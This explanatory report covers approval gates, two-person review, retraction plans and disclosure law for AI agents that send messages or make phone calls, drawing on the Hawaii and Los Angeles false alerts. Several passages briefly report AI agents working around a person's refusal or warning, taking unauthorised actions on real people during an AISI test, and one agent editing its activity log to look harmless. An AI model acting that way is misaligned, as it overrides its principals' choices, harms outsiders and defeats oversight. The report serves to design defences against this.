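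A refusal needs as much care as an approval. One practitioner whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and continued in some other way, so the practitioner could not tell whether it still respected the limits. When the centre's manager refused the hall announcement about the dance class, the assistant proposed phone calls next. The prompt should let her specify whether she is refusing the wording, the channel or any output on the subject.

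The gate must enforce the person's choice. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around a warning in 64% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 19%. Most of these situations had low stakes, but a person who has refused an announcement shouldn't have to refuse it again in a different form.

### Tying the approval to the output

The agent could send a different message from the one the manager read, unless the gate ties her approval to the exact output. *Authorization you build*, a UT Austin slide set, describes a way to do this for a message.

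1. The agent prepares the complete output, and the gate locks it.
2. The gate computes a short fingerprint, like the one in a signed alert, from the content, recipients, channel and time.
3. The person approves. The gate stores the fingerprint with the person's identity, an expiry time and a single-use number that prevents repeats.
4. Just before sending, the gate computes the fingerprint again and checks that the facts behind the message still hold.
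5. If anything differs, the approval lapses and the person gets a new prompt. Otherwise the gate sends the output and records what the receiving service reported.

The expiry time in the slides' example is 15 minutes. That suits a hall announcement, but a newsletter planned for Friday needs a longer one, which makes the check just before sending more important.

The owner has to decide how closely some details, such as the recipients, must match what was approved. A mailing list for an exam class should stay exactly the same, so adding one address cancels the approval. In a 400-member chat, people join and leave all the time, so that rule would keep cancelling approvals needlessly. For that chat, the gate can tie the approval to the group and a maximum size, perhaps 410.

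For audio, the person should approve the recording, because speech software may mispronounce a name or use an odd tone, which the text won't reveal. For a link, the fingerprint covers only the web address, and somebody can change the page after the approval. If the page belongs to the owner, the gate can store a fingerprint of the page too. Otherwise the person should open the link before approving, though the page may still change later.

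### No answer means no sending

Sometimes nobody answers the confirmation prompt. According to the slides, an agent should not treat an operator's absence as permission. In 2025, the ChatGPT agent paused on sensitive websites such as email if the user became inactive. A gate on messages should also pause and let the prompt expire.

Yan suggests a short countdown for reversible actions, after which the action goes ahead unless the user cancels it. This could work for moving a file, but a message could go out while a manager is at the dentist, and she would be responsible for something she never saw. A countdown is safer after she has approved the message, when it gives her a last chance to notice a mistake.

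If the manager doesn't answer within ten minutes, the gate can pass the prompt to the deputy, since dancers need to hear about a cancelled class before it starts. The gate should never pass on a prompt the manager has refused, or the agent could keep asking until someone says yes. The manager can also approve exact texts in advance for foreseeable events, such as a snow closure, and let the deputy release them.

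### Calls that can't wait for approval

A phone call moves too fast for an agent's owner to confirm each output. If the owner took nine seconds to approve each sentence, as Yan's participants did for each prompt, the other person would probably hang up.

The owner therefore has to approve the call's purpose and maximum length beforehand, along with the facts the agent may give and the commitments it may make. Yan's participants approved a single line about calling the airport to confirm a flight. That line doesn't specify whether the agent may give out a booking number or accept a later flight.

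During the call, the gate can control much of what the agent can do, though it can't evaluate every sentence. It can withhold facts the agent doesn't need and block a booking or payment the owner hasn't approved. If the system turns text into speech, a program can also search each sentence for forbidden information, such as a home address, before the other person hears it. Some models produce speech directly, so there is no text to search first.

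If an agent promises a booking over the phone but the gate blocks it, the promise can still cause trouble because the other person may rely on it. For anything outside its limits, the agent should say that a colleague has to decide, and then hand over the call. *OpenAI Presence brings trusted AI agents to production*, a blog post by the software vendor Appwrite, describes such handovers for OpenAI's business agents.

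Handover points should be specific. The agent should hand the call to a person when the other party asks for a human, makes a complaint, sounds distressed or wants a commitment that the owner has not approved. The agent may misjudge distress, so there should be at least one way to reach a person that doesn't depend on its judgement, such as pressing zero to connect directly to the office.

The centre's assistant is allowed to reserve an open place for a caller. When a father asks for a place in a judo class that is full, the assistant tries to put him through to the office. Nobody is there, so it takes his number and tells him the deputy will ring back. It doesn't promise him a place. The deputy gets the number with a two-line account of the call, so the father doesn't have to explain everything again.

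### Approving on behalf of strangers

Nearly all of Yan's participants approved the unrequested airport call, but most of those who decided on every action refused the unrequested public post. One reason may be that the person who answers a prompt doesn't bear the burden on the recipients. A needless call takes up an airport employee's time without harming the user, while the post lets strangers know that the user's home may be empty.

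The call also seems more useful than the post, which could explain the result, and two actions are too few to show that people protect themselves better than they protect others. But nothing in the prompt gave participants a reason to think about the employee.

The research also lacks the views of people who receive an agent's calls or messages. Yan defined overreach by what the user had asked for, Anthropic looked for dangerous commands, and Zhong and colleagues collected reports of damaged, lost or leaked files. If an owner requested 400 unwelcome calls and approved each one, none of these measures would count that as a problem.

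Better information in the prompt helps a little. The prompt can show that a call would arrive at six in the morning where the recipient lives, or that this would be the third notification today for 400 people. Quiet hours, rate limits and a recipient's request for no further contact should still apply after an ordinary approval, because a warning won't stop an owner who doesn't care.

Many owners care about the recipients, often because they will meet them again. The centre's manager hears about an annoying announcement the next morning, usually from several people. Someone whose agent phones twenty plumbers for a quote will never meet the nineteen they don't hire. Contacts with strangers therefore need the tightest limits. Two-person approval wouldn't help much, because a second employee normally wants what the first one wants.

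### The centre's prompt

In March, the spring concert has to move to another day. The manager asks the assistant to announce the new date, and it drafts a post for the public page. Since posts there have an "ask" rule, the gate shows her this prompt.

| Part of the prompt | What the manager sees |
|---|---|
| Exact words | "The spring concert has moved to Saturday 20 March at 18:00 in the main hall. Our pianist, Rosa Lind, will be in hospital on the original date." |
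| Recipients | Anyone, including 5,000 followers |
| Channel | The centre's public page, as "Community centre assistant" |
| Time | As soon as you approve; this prompt expires at 16:15 |
| Withdrawal | You can delete the post, but people may already have read or copied it |
| Your request | "Tell people the spring concert is now on Saturday 20 March at six" (your login, 16:00) |
| Not in your request | The room; the pianist's name and the reason for the change |
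| Choices | Post; edit; refuse this wording; refuse this channel; refuse any output about the change |

The assistant had found the reason in an email from the pianist. The grant for the public page doesn't cover information about anyone's health, but the gate's fixed rules didn't catch this detail. A second model compared the post with the request and listed what the post had added.

The manager deletes the sentence about the pianist. That changes the fingerprint, so the gate shows her the shorter text, and she approves it. Just before posting, the gate compares the post with the hall timetable. The deputy has since moved the concert to half past six, so the approval lapses and nothing appears on the page.

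The assistant prepares a new post with the later time. By then the manager is on the phone to the caterers, and she doesn't answer the prompt. Ten minutes later the prompt goes to the deputy, who reads the one remaining sentence, checks the date against the poster in the corridor and approves the post.

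## Preventing and correcting false alarms

Unlike the concert post, which could wait ten minutes for the deputy, a warning of danger often can't be delayed, and the person who approves it may have misunderstood what is happening. In January 2018, an officer at the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency answered "yes" to a confirmation prompt and sent the whole state a false warning that a ballistic missile was on its way.

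### Thirty-eight minutes in Hawaii

*False Emergency Alert in Hawaii* (Wiley, 2018) reconstructs the events of that morning for the FCC, and *False Ballistic Missile Alert Investigation for January 13, 2018* (Oliveira, 2018) does so for the state. The agency had spent months practising for a missile attack. Each drill was supposed to end with a test message that went no further than IPAWS, the federal gateway.

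The midnight shift's supervisor decided to run an unannounced drill at the eight o'clock shift change, because it would be a difficult time to respond. A few minutes beforehand, the supervisor mentioned this to the day shift's supervisor, who thought the drill was for the departing shift and so was not in the room to oversee it.

At about 8:05 the midnight supervisor phoned the day shift's officers, pretending to be the US military's Pacific Command, and played a recording. The recording began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise", but the text in between was written for a real alert and included the sentence "This is not a drill."

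One officer later said they had heard that sentence but not the word "exercise". The agency's software listed tests and live alerts in the same menu, under the same login, and the officer chose the live missile alert. The confirmation prompt read "Are you sure that you want to send this Alert?" The prompt had the same wording for tests and did not show the message, and nobody else had to approve the alert.

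| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8:07 | The officer clicks "yes", and the alert goes to phones, radio and television |
| 8:08 | The officer's own phone sounds the alert, the first sign in the room that it is live |
| 8:09 | The agency's director tells the governor that the alert is false |
| 8:12 | The agency cancels the alert |
| 8:20 | The agency posts on Facebook and Twitter that there is no missile |
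| 8:24 | The governor shares the post, having not known his Twitter password earlier |
| 8:45 | The agency sends a correction to phones, radio and television |

The director knew within two minutes that there was no missile, but a public correction took 13 minutes to appear on social media and 38 minutes to go out over the alert channels. Little of that delay came from checking facts. A colleague told the officer to cancel the alert, but the officer sat without responding until another colleague took over the mouse and cancelled it. The cancellation stopped the alert from reaching more phones, but did not send an all-clear to those that had already received it.

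Staff then wrongly believed they had to consult FEMA, the federal emergency agency that runs IPAWS. They got through on the second attempt. FEMA agreed to their plan within 45 seconds, but staff still had to write the correction.

The agency's missile checklist had 20 steps, and staff had practised with it 26 times, but it had no step for a false alert. One branch of the agency had already noticed that an all-clear message was missing. The Office of the Governor of Hawaii's *Brigadier General Kenneth Hara releases All Hazards Preparedness Improvement Action Plan* (2018) adds that the checklist had no step for notifying the agency's press officer.

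Because the officer refused to speak to the FCC, Wiley left open whether the officer had believed the missile was real or had picked the wrong line in the menu. The FCC's final report in April accepted that the officer had believed it was real, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FCC’s final report on false missile alert cites human error* (2018). Oliveira recommended a prompt that names a "Real World Ballistic Missile Alert". It should stop someone who has picked the wrong line, but an officer who believed the missile was real would still have clicked "yes".

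### What Hawaii changed and what the FCC advised

Hawaii introduced several reforms within weeks of the false missile alert, and the FCC made eleven recommendations to alerting agencies across the country. NPSTC's *FCC Releases Final Report on False Hawaii Missile Alert* (2018) lists both the reforms and the recommendations, and the table groups them by the weakness each one addresses.

| Weakness | Hawaii's reform | The FCC's recommendations |
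|---|---|---|
| One person could send a missile alert | Two officers must validate every alert and test | More than one authorised person validates all tests and any alert that reaches much of the population |
| Tests and live alerts shared a menu | The agency asked its software supplier to separate them | Separate the two, name the alert in the prompt, and practise in a closed environment |
| The drill recording contained real alert text | The agency suspended missile drills | Limit who may write or change drill messages |
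| Nobody supervised the drill | A supervisor must oversee every drill | A supervisor approves and oversees tests, and agencies think carefully before running unannounced ones |
| No correction was ready | The agency wrote templates for corrections | Write rules for tests, alerts and corrections, write a procedure for false alerts, and plan the use of social media |
| Phone lines jammed, and stations and officials lacked a shared plan | None reported | Set up backup lines, including priority phone services, and review procedures every year with the state's emergency communications committee |

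The state also replaced the agency's administrator. Oliveira wanted to end drills at shift changes and give staff a separate computer to practise on.

The FCC's *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency* (2018) concludes that reasonable safeguards would have prevented both the false alert and the delay in correcting it. Oliveira gives more weight to the role of the officer who sent the alert. Colleagues had raised concerns about the officer for over ten years, and the officer had confused drills with real events at least twice before. But an agency that knows this about an employee has even more reason not to let one person alert the whole state.

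### An evacuation warning for ten million people

Seven years later, a false alert reached far more people, although the operator had made no visible mistake. On 9 January 2025, during several wildfires, Los Angeles County meant to send an evacuation warning about the Kenneth Fire to people in Calabasas, Agoura Hills and part of West Hills. The warning went to nearly 10 million residents and some people in neighbouring counties, according to the county's *Emergency Alert Sent in Error* (2025).

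The message said the warning was for "your area" without naming a place, as a letter from the Office of Congressman Robert Garcia (2025) shows. Someone forty miles from the fire could not tell from the message that it wasn't for them.

Los Angeles County (2025) told Congress that the operator had targeted the alert correctly and that the error became obvious only when the public received the alert. *Congressman Robert Garcia Releases Oversight Report on Lessons From Kenneth Fire* (Office of Congressman Robert Garcia, 2025) explains that the outline of the evacuation area never reached the IPAWS channel for phone alerts. The county's software, made by Genasys, did not warn anyone that the outline was missing.

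Nobody has fully established why it was missing. Garcia's office calls it a software failure, while Genasys blames a disrupted network and says its software did not fail. The company's engineers could not reproduce the error. According to KNX News' *L.A. County report on fire alerting ignores major glitch during emergency*, the county's later review of its fire alerts left out the incident because it concerned a different fire, although Garcia's report had suggested examining the cause more closely.

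A network fault may well have lost the outline, as Genasys says, but networks often fail in emergencies, and the software should have refused to send an alert with no area. Genasys says that within 48 hours it added checks that compare the area across channels before an alert goes out. The software now also warns operators before they alert the whole county.

The county used the state's alert system until 30 January and added the date and time to its message templates. Garcia's office also called for more money for IPAWS, performance standards for phone alerts, and phone maps that show people where they are relative to the danger. It wanted FEMA to finish certifying alert software and its users, which Congress had required five years earlier.

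An output gate needs the same protection against missing information. If the recipient field is empty, the gate should block the message, because the sending service might otherwise deliver it to everyone.

### Tests that can't reach the public

AI agents have also reached real people during a test. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, ran a cybersecurity challenge for agents 122 times. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 10 runs in which agents took a total of 19 actions on real people and organisations without permission.

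AISI deliberately made the conditions permissive by giving the agents access to the open internet and switching off some of the safety filters that ordinary users get. Most of the actions belonged to one connected series, so 10 in 122 is a poor guide to how often agents would do this elsewhere. AISI found no evidence of real harm, partly because a person an agent tried to mislead refused to cooperate.

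AISI discovered the incident on 28 July and contained it about an hour later, but the actions had begun on 25 July. AISI had no monitoring designed to follow the test as it ran. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that a lack of monitoring was the common failure in this and several similar incidents.

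In Hawaii, a person mistook a drill for an attack. The agents may have made the opposite mistake and taken real people for part of the test, though AISI can't yet say what they understood. Either mistake could affect outsiders only because the person or agents had access to a live channel.

A test therefore needs channels that can't reach the public, whatever the person or agent believes. Wiley found that other alerting agencies commonly keep live alerts in a separate application or behind a separate choice at login, and that some software marks tests with colours or watermarks. Colours help people, but an AI agent might never see them. The test copy of an agent should have no login for the live chat, phone line or loudspeakers, and its network should block everything except the test channels. Its messages can go to a practice chat with staff who have agreed to take part, and its calls can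 go to a phone on somebody's desk.

The main objection to closed tests is that they are less realistic. The supervisor in Hawaii held the drill at the shift change because it would be hard, and AISI allowed internet access because a real attacker would have it. Some faults, like the one in Los Angeles, appear only on the live system. AISI responded by controlling internet access more tightly, monitoring tests as they run and redesigning them. By October it had resumed most of its testing, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

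Owners sometimes need to test a live channel too, for example to check that people at the back of a hall can hear the loudspeakers. A person should send the test, to as few people as possible, in words that do no harm if somebody misses the word "test". "This is a test of the hall speakers" is safer than a rehearsed evacuation order. The FCC advised agencies to keep "This is not a drill" out of their test messages for the same reason.

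### What a second person adds

Hawaii's most important reform was two-person approval, which requires two authorised people to approve each output before it goes out. In *Hawaii False Missile Alert*, McGinnis (2018) told the Senate that requiring a second officer's approval would have prevented the alert, because only the sender believed the threat was real; the others in the room had heard the word "exercise".

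A second person does much less when both people are likely to make the same mistake. In Yan's user study, 30 of the 34 people who decided on every action approved a phone call that nobody had requested. If two such people decided independently, the chance that both would approve the call is

(30/34) × (30/34) ≈ 0.78

With two approvers, about 78% of such calls would still go ahead, compared with 88% with one and 69% with three. For the public post about the user's travels, which only 7 of the 34 approved, a second approver would cut the chance of it going out from 21% to 4%. Two-person approval therefore works best against mistakes that most people notice.

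Even 78% is optimistic, because colleagues rarely decide independently. They share the same training and deadline, and someone who sees that a colleague has approved a message may read it less carefully. If the second person always follows the first, 88% of the calls go ahead and the second approval only adds delay.

The second person therefore needs different information from the first. In Los Angeles, a colleague looking at the operator's screen would have seen the same correct map and approved it. Someone who checked what IPAWS had received might have noticed that the area was missing. With an AI agent, one person can read the message while the other checks the facts behind it, by phoning the teacher or looking into the room. Neither should see the other's answer before giving their own.

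The second person also needs the power to refuse. A junior employee may find it hard to block a message that the director has just approved, so a refusal should hold the message without the employee having to justify it on the spot.

Each approver needs their own login. Oliveira suggested that the software require a supervisor's password, but in Hawaii the day supervisor was out of the room. If supervisors are often away, staff will eventually learn the password, and one person can then give both approvals.

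### When waiting costs lives

Two days before the false warning in Los Angeles, the county was slow to send real ones. During the January fires, an official at the command post would phone or text a colleague at the operations centre, who then updated the software and sent the alert. OPB's *LA County response to deadly fires slowed by lack of resources* (2025) reports that this took 20 to 30 minutes, down from 30 to 60 under an older system. Genasys says its software cut the average to six minutes, but the two figures may not measure the same steps.

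In an excerpt from the review published by Los Angeles County, firefighters in Altadena recalled suggesting shortly before midnight on 7 January that people in the foothills evacuate because of the Eaton Fire, but their commanders did not recall this. The command post requested further evacuation messages at about 3:00, and they went out at 3:25, covering areas west of Lake Avenue first.

All 17 deaths confirmed in the first weeks were in parts of west Altadena that received evacuation orders many hours after the fire began, according to FireRescue1's *Report criticizes L.A. County wildfire response*. An earlier order might have saved some of these people. The main fire front did not cross into west Altadena until after 5:00, but a building there was already burning at 12:55.

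Most of that delay came before anyone had decided to send a message. A second approval would have added little if it took one minute, but it could have added a great deal if the approver was asleep.

Suppose a second person must approve every alert, one in 20 proposed alerts is false, and the second person catches half of the false ones. Out of 40 alerts, that person stops one false alert and delays 38 true ones. The rule is worth having only if one false alert does more harm than 38 delays. Delaying notice of a class change by ten minutes does almost no harm, so preventing even a small mistake can justify the check. For a fire, a 20-minute delay could do far more harm than a false alert.

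Owners can often shorten the delay without giving up the check. Both approvers can be on duty at the same time and agree on the wording in advance, so that they only have to decide whether the danger is real. For warnings of danger, one approver should be able to send the message alone if the other hasn't answered within a minute or two. Other messages aren't sent if an approver doesn't answer, but holding back a warning could leave people in a burning house. As with exemptions from rate limits, a person, not the agent, decides whether to use this exception.

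### A plan for taking it back

Some false messages will get past every check. Officials in Hawaii spent most of the 38 minutes deciding what to do next. An owner can make those decisions before the agent sends its first message.

The plan starts with a stop control, the switch outside the agent that suspends its grants. It should also clear the gate's queue and cancel any repeats scheduled in the sending service. Any staff member should be able to use it, because the person who sent the message may be too confused to act, as the officer in Hawaii was, and stopping an agent by mistake rarely does much harm.

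People who have already received the message need a retraction through the same channel. The FCC recommended this after the false alert in Hawaii, which most people had received on their phones, but which was first corrected on social media. The gate should send the retraction to everyone the message reached, which may be many more people than the owner intended.

A retraction has to specify what was wrong and what people should do now. Hawaii's was simple because nobody was in danger. In Los Angeles, the warning still applied to people near the Kenneth Fire, so the county had to tell everyone else to ignore it without sending people near the fire back home. The county cancelled the warning within 2 minutes and 47 seconds and sent the corrected message 20 minutes later.

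The retraction should also identify the message it corrects and include the time that message was sent. For days after the false warning, some phones in Los Angeles County kept receiving old alerts. Garcia's office attributed the problem to overloaded networks, alerts without unique numbers and alerts that stayed active for too long, though officials had first blamed phone masts that had regained power. Without a time on each message, people can't tell whether an alert that arrives after a correction is new.

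The owner can write most of the retraction in advance and exempt it from the rate limits. Releasing it requires more care than pressing the stop control. Somebody has to confirm first that the alarm was false, because telling people that a real fire is a false alarm could kill them.

The person responsible for retracting false alarms needs to be identified by name and to have a deputy and working logins. Hawaii's staff lost time because they did not know they could send a correction on their own authority. In Los Angeles, the county's policies did not clearly specify who was responsible for issuing evacuation warnings and orders, according to a summary of the review by Los Angeles County (2025). An agent can prepare the retraction, but it can't take responsibility for it. Martin made a similar point about agents in general to Scientific American, arguing that people have to answer for what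 agents do because people create them and give them their tasks.

Finally, the gate should log who requested each message, who approved it, its exact words, its intended and actual recipients, whether it was a test, and when it was sent, stopped or corrected. The agent must not be able to change the log. AISI found that one of its agents had edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

A log is more reliable than memory. In May 2026, eight months after reviewing the Los Angeles fires, the consultancy McChrystal Group (2026) had to amend its account of the disputed conversation about Altadena because new text messages had come to light. Field staff had sent them to their commanders at 11:30 and 11:32 that night. The review's findings did not change, but a shared log would have contained those messages from the start.

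### The centre's evacuation message

If there is a fire at the community centre, the alarm gets people out of the building without the assistant's involvement. But members on their way to a class also need to know to stay away, so the manager writes a message for the chat and a plan for retracting it.

| Part of the plan | The centre's rule |
|---|---|
| Message | "We are evacuating the centre. Please stay away until we write again." |
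| Proposing it | The assistant or any member of staff |
| Approving it | The manager and the deputy, each with their own login and without seeing the other's answer |
| No answer | After two minutes, one of them may send it alone |
| Stop control | A button in the office that suspends the assistant and clears the gate's queue |
| Retraction | "There is no evacuation. The message we sent at this time was a mistake, and classes are running as usual." The gate fills in the time |
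| Person responsible | The manager, or the deputy when she is away |
| Log | The gate keeps it, and the assistant can't change it |
| Practice | A copy of the assistant that can post only to a chat with three members of staff |

Neither the message nor the retraction counts towards the daily limit on chat posts. The manager can wait two minutes for a second approval because the people in the building don't depend on the message.

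One Thursday in May, a member emails to say that she can hear a fire alarm at the centre. The assistant reads the email and proposes the evacuation message. The deputy, who is at home, finds the email convincing and approves the message. The manager is stacking chairs in the hall and has left her phone in the office. After two minutes, the deputy sends the message alone at 16:05 and asks the assistant to cancel the evening's classes.

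In the hall, a dancer looks at her phone and asks the manager whether they should all be outside. The manager runs to the office and presses the stop button before the cancellations go out. The alarm panel shows nothing, and through the window she sees children lining up in the playground of the school next door, where the alarm is still ringing. She releases the retraction at 16:09. By then one father has left work to fetch his son, and she phones him herself.

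The next morning she and the deputy read the log together. It shows that he approved the message based on one email, when he was somewhere he couldn't see or hear the building. She changes the rule so that only someone at the centre may send the message alone, and he asks her to keep her phone in her pocket.

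## Telling people they are dealing with an AI and letting them refuse

A restaurant that answers a call from a customer's AI agent may not know whose agent it is, or even that it is talking to software, so it may not know whom to complain to if something goes wrong. Such calls became an ordinary consumer product in the United States in November 2026. Phone calling became widely available in Grok Bot, the agent from Elon Musk's AI company xAI, early that month, and Meta opened the same feature in Muse to all paying subscribers about a week later.

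### What Muse and Grok Bot disclose

Keverenge reported that Muse phones restaurants, insurers, cable companies and other US businesses to make reservations or deal with customer service. Meta has announced no plans for it to call private individuals. Grok Bot can call private individuals, but Cursor's *Grok Bot Terms* require customers to call only people who have agreed to hear from them, and prohibit using the calls for marketing, mass calling, harassment or impersonation.

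It is hard to say when a business has agreed to deal with an AI. *Grok Bot Can Now Make Phone Calls for You* (Hembree, 2026) describes a demonstration in which Peter Yang, who makes videos about technology, had Grok Bot negotiate his internet bill with Comcast. During the call of about 25 minutes, the agent turned down three attempts to sell extra services. It asked Yang before accepting the final terms, which he says will save him nearly $500 a year. Comcast invites calls from its customers, but nobody asked whether it wanted calls from their software. Hembree thinks a local business owner who answers the phone in person might mind more than a national company would.

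Grok Bot identifies itself on calls as a virtual assistant calling on the customer's behalf, and the terms warn that calls may be recorded. The customer can't change or switch off these disclosures. According to EconoTimes' *Grok Adds Approval-Based Calling for Verified U.S. Users*, the user approves each call before it starts, follows a live transcript, and can take over or hang up.

The business has a much weaker right to refuse. Under the terms, the provider "may" honour opt-out requests at its sole discretion. Grok Bot also used to call from temporary numbers that the provider could reassign, so a business that blocked a number might have blocked the next customer assigned that number instead of the one it meant to block. By 4 December, calls could come from the user's own verified number, which makes blocking more useful.

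However, the terms also state that anyone who uses Grok Bot agrees to receive its AI-voiced calls on behalf of other users. Someone who signed up to get a cheaper internet bill has therefore formally agreed to take calls from strangers' agents. Few users will have noticed this clause, so an owner shouldn't treat it as permission to call them.

Meta's rules for Muse are less clear. *Introducing Muse* (2026) promises that the agent will ask its user for approval before sending an email or making a purchase. Meta has no known public rule on whether Muse tells people on the phone that it is an AI, records the call or keeps a list of businesses that have refused.

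*Meta Tests Muse AI Agent Calls That Are Actually Made By Humans* (Koebler, 2026) reports that call-centre workers made some Muse calls in a test. *Meta is testing human callers behind its Muse AI agent, Reuters reports* (Stanciuc, 2026) says that contractors quietly placed some of the calls and that Meta's own staff raised privacy concerns. An "AI" label would have been false on those calls, and a user who gave Muse an account number for the cable company might not have expected a stranger to read it out. The label has to be true of whoever is speaking, so it has to change when a person takes over.

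Muse users can also make calls without Meta's own calling feature. Bland, which sells phone calling to software developers, explains how to connect Muse to its service and give the agent its own US number within seconds. Bland's sample instruction tells Muse to introduce itself as "my assistant", which a shopkeeper could easily take to mean a person.

### Who answers for the call

The Grok Bot terms make the customer the "caller of record", solely responsible for obeying telephone and recording laws. Customers are responsible for what the agent does even if they didn't intend or authorise it, so they would have to deal with a two-year contract that the agent agreed to and nobody asked for, to use Hembree's example. They must also cover the provider's costs if somebody makes a claim over their calls. The provider accepts liability only where its own gross negligence or wilful misconduct directly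 caused the loss.

Courts and tribunals, not the contract between a customer and a provider, decide what each of them owes the business that answered the call. So far they have said little about calling agents. In the nearest well-known case, a Canadian small-claims tribunal ruled in 2024 that Air Canada had to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about a refund. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

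The owner should answer to the recipient, who shouldn't have to work out which company's model said what. But the provider should answer for what it controls. The Grok Bot customer can't change the disclosure, doesn't decide which opt-outs the provider honours, and has probably never read a recording law. PYMNTS's *Grok Bot Calls Customer Service, but Humans Remain on the Hook* (2026) reports that the terms instead make the user responsible for complying with recording and robocall laws. California and several other states require everyone on a confidential call to consent to recording, so a customer who has the bot ask for a dentist's opening hours could break the law if the call is recorded without consent.

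### What US telephone law requires

The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 restricts calls that use an artificial or prerecorded voice. The FCC ruled in February 2024 that AI-generated voices count as artificial under this law, less than three weeks after New Hampshire voters received calls imitating President Biden. Whether the caller needs consent depends on the kind of line and the purpose of the call.

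| Call with an AI voice to | Consent needed, except in emergencies |
|---|---|
| A mobile phone | Prior consent for almost any purpose, and written consent for advertising |
| A home landline | Written consent for advertising; none for a limited number of non-commercial calls |
| A business landline | None under this rule |

Someone who receives an unlawful call can sue for $500, or up to $1,500 if the caller broke the law knowingly.

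Under the federal rules as of July 2026, callers using an artificial voice had to say at the start who was responsible for the call, and they also had to give a phone number. Advertising calls also needed an automatic way to opt out. Sales calls to homes were lawful only between 8 a.m. and 9 p.m. in the recipient's local time. People could withdraw consent by any reasonable means, and the caller then had up to ten business days to stop. The FCC changed its opt-out rules from 25 November, so some of these details may be out of date.

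An output gate can apply a refusal before the call ends. The ten business days allowed for this made some sense when a company had to send the request to several departments.

### One person's call to one business

Congress wrote the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 with machines that dialled thousands of people in mind. Nobody has settled how it applies when a customer's AI agent calls a single plumber for a quote.

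If the plumber has a landline at a workshop, the agent needs no consent under the artificial-voice rule. But many plumbers work from a mobile, and the agent can't tell from the digits of a US number which kind it is. The plumber has published the number, and in 1992 the FCC took the view that people who knowingly release their numbers have in effect invited calls, unless they have given other instructions, though it wasn't considering anything like Muse. A "no AI callers" notice on the plumber's website would probably count as other instructions, if the agent reads the page.

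It is also unclear who counts as the caller. Since 2015 the FCC has looked at who took the steps needed to place the call and how deeply a calling service was involved. The user picks the business and approves the call, but the provider supplies the voice, the wording and often the number. Naming the user as the caller of record doesn't bind the FCC or a judge. Since a Supreme Court decision in June 2025, trial courts no longer have to follow the FCC's reading of this law, so two courts could disagree about the same kind of call.

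Until someone decides, a cautious owner can treat every number as a mobile number, let the agent call only numbers that businesses publish for customers, and have it stop at the first objection. These precautions would probably satisfy a strict court and place little burden on the owner.

### The petition for political calls without consent

Club for Growth, a conservative advocacy group, has asked the FCC to let political callers use prerecorded or AI voices in calls to mobile phones without the prior consent now required. According to *Stop Efforts to Greenlight AI Robocalls Ahead of the Midterms* (Rouzer, 2026), the proposal would allow up to three calls in 30 days and require callers to stop within 10 days of being asked.

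There is a reasonable case for this allowance. Non-commercial callers already have it for home landlines, which many voters no longer have. Campaigns with little money could reach people they can't afford to reach now. The law also lets the FCC exempt calls that cost the recipient nothing, provided it limits the number of calls.

Rouzer, writing for the National Consumer Law Center, answers that the cap does little to limit calls because it applies separately to each of the many committees, campaigns and non-profits that could call. If 20 groups each called the maximum number of times, a voter could lawfully get 60 calls in a month. Someone who asked a group ten days before an election to stop calling could keep getting its calls until polling day. Rouzer also fears imitations of well-known voices, and AI conversations that distort facts or push people towards extremism.

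The number of callers seems the stronger objection, since it holds even if every call is accurate. Limits per debt and per agent have the same weakness. Political speech can also reach mobiles without the petition, because a volunteer who dials by hand needs no consent. Granting the petition would reduce the labor each call takes. A volunteer can make perhaps a few dozen calls in an evening, and an AI system has no such limit.

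The Dispute Index's *Political AI robocalls without consent* (2026) lists FCC Commissioner Anna Gomez, Common Cause and the Center for Democracy and Technology among the petition's opponents. The petition was still pending on 20 October, and no decision was known by early December, after the midterm elections.

### The European duty to say "AI"

In the European Union, the duty to disclose applies to calls on any kind of phone line. Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI. The disclosure must be clear and come no later than the first interaction. It must also meet accessibility requirements, so a notice on a website wouldn't be enough for a phone call.

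There are two exceptions. Providers needn't tell people they are dealing with an AI if that would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person in the circumstances. This may cover a cartoon robot on a shop's website, but a fluent voice on the phone is no longer obviously artificial. The other exception is for systems that the law authorises for detecting or investigating crime, unless the public uses them to report crimes.

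This duty has applied since 2 August 2026, and that year's amendments didn't postpone it. They postponed a different duty in the same article until 2 December 2026, but only for systems already on the market before August. That duty requires providers to mark AI-generated sound, images and text so that software can recognise them. A breach of Article 50 can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

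The duty falls on the provider, so it applies even if the owner is a private person who doesn't know the law exists. Some companies have built the disclosure into their products. WebChatAgent's *AI Phone Agent & Voice Channel (Beta)* describes a phone assistant that says it is an AI straight after the greeting, and the company's customers can't turn this off. The assistant stores a transcript only if the caller agrees, and the call continues either way.

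Article 50 requires only disclosure, though. It doesn't require the agent to name its owner, accept a refusal or offer a person to talk to. Other rules fill a few of these gaps.

| Rule | What it adds | Where it falls short for agents |
|---|---|---|
| EU ePrivacy Directive | Prior consent for automated marketing calls to individuals | Other calls |
| California, recorded calls (2025) | A live person must introduce the recording and mention an AI-generated voice | Written for recordings, not conversations |
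| California, bots (2019) | No bots that hide what they are to sell something or sway a vote | Covers online contact, not the phone |
| Utah (2024) | A business must admit to using generative AI if a consumer clearly asks | The consumer has to ask |
| Maine (2025) | A business may not let a chatbot pass for a person without telling the consumer | Protects consumers only |

The Utah and Maine laws are written for cases where a company runs the AI and a consumer is on the other end. When a customer's agent phones a restaurant, those roles are reversed, and neither law gives the waiter who answers a right to know that the caller is an AI.

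### The first ten seconds

An agent should say that it is an AI before it asks for anything. The phrase "virtual assistant", used in Grok Bot's terms, isn't ideal because it is also a job title for people who do office work remotely. The support line for Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, has a plainer greeting. Tech Newsday's *SpaceX rolls out Grok AI voice assistant for Starlink customer support* (2026) quotes it as "Hi there, I'm an AI assistant powered by Grok."

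That is enough for people who have dialled Starlink, because they know whom they are calling. Someone who picks up an unexpected call also needs to know who the agent is calling for and why, whether anyone is recording, and how to make it stop. A stranger will listen for roughly ten seconds, which is enough time for 25 words at a normal speaking pace of about 150 words a minute.

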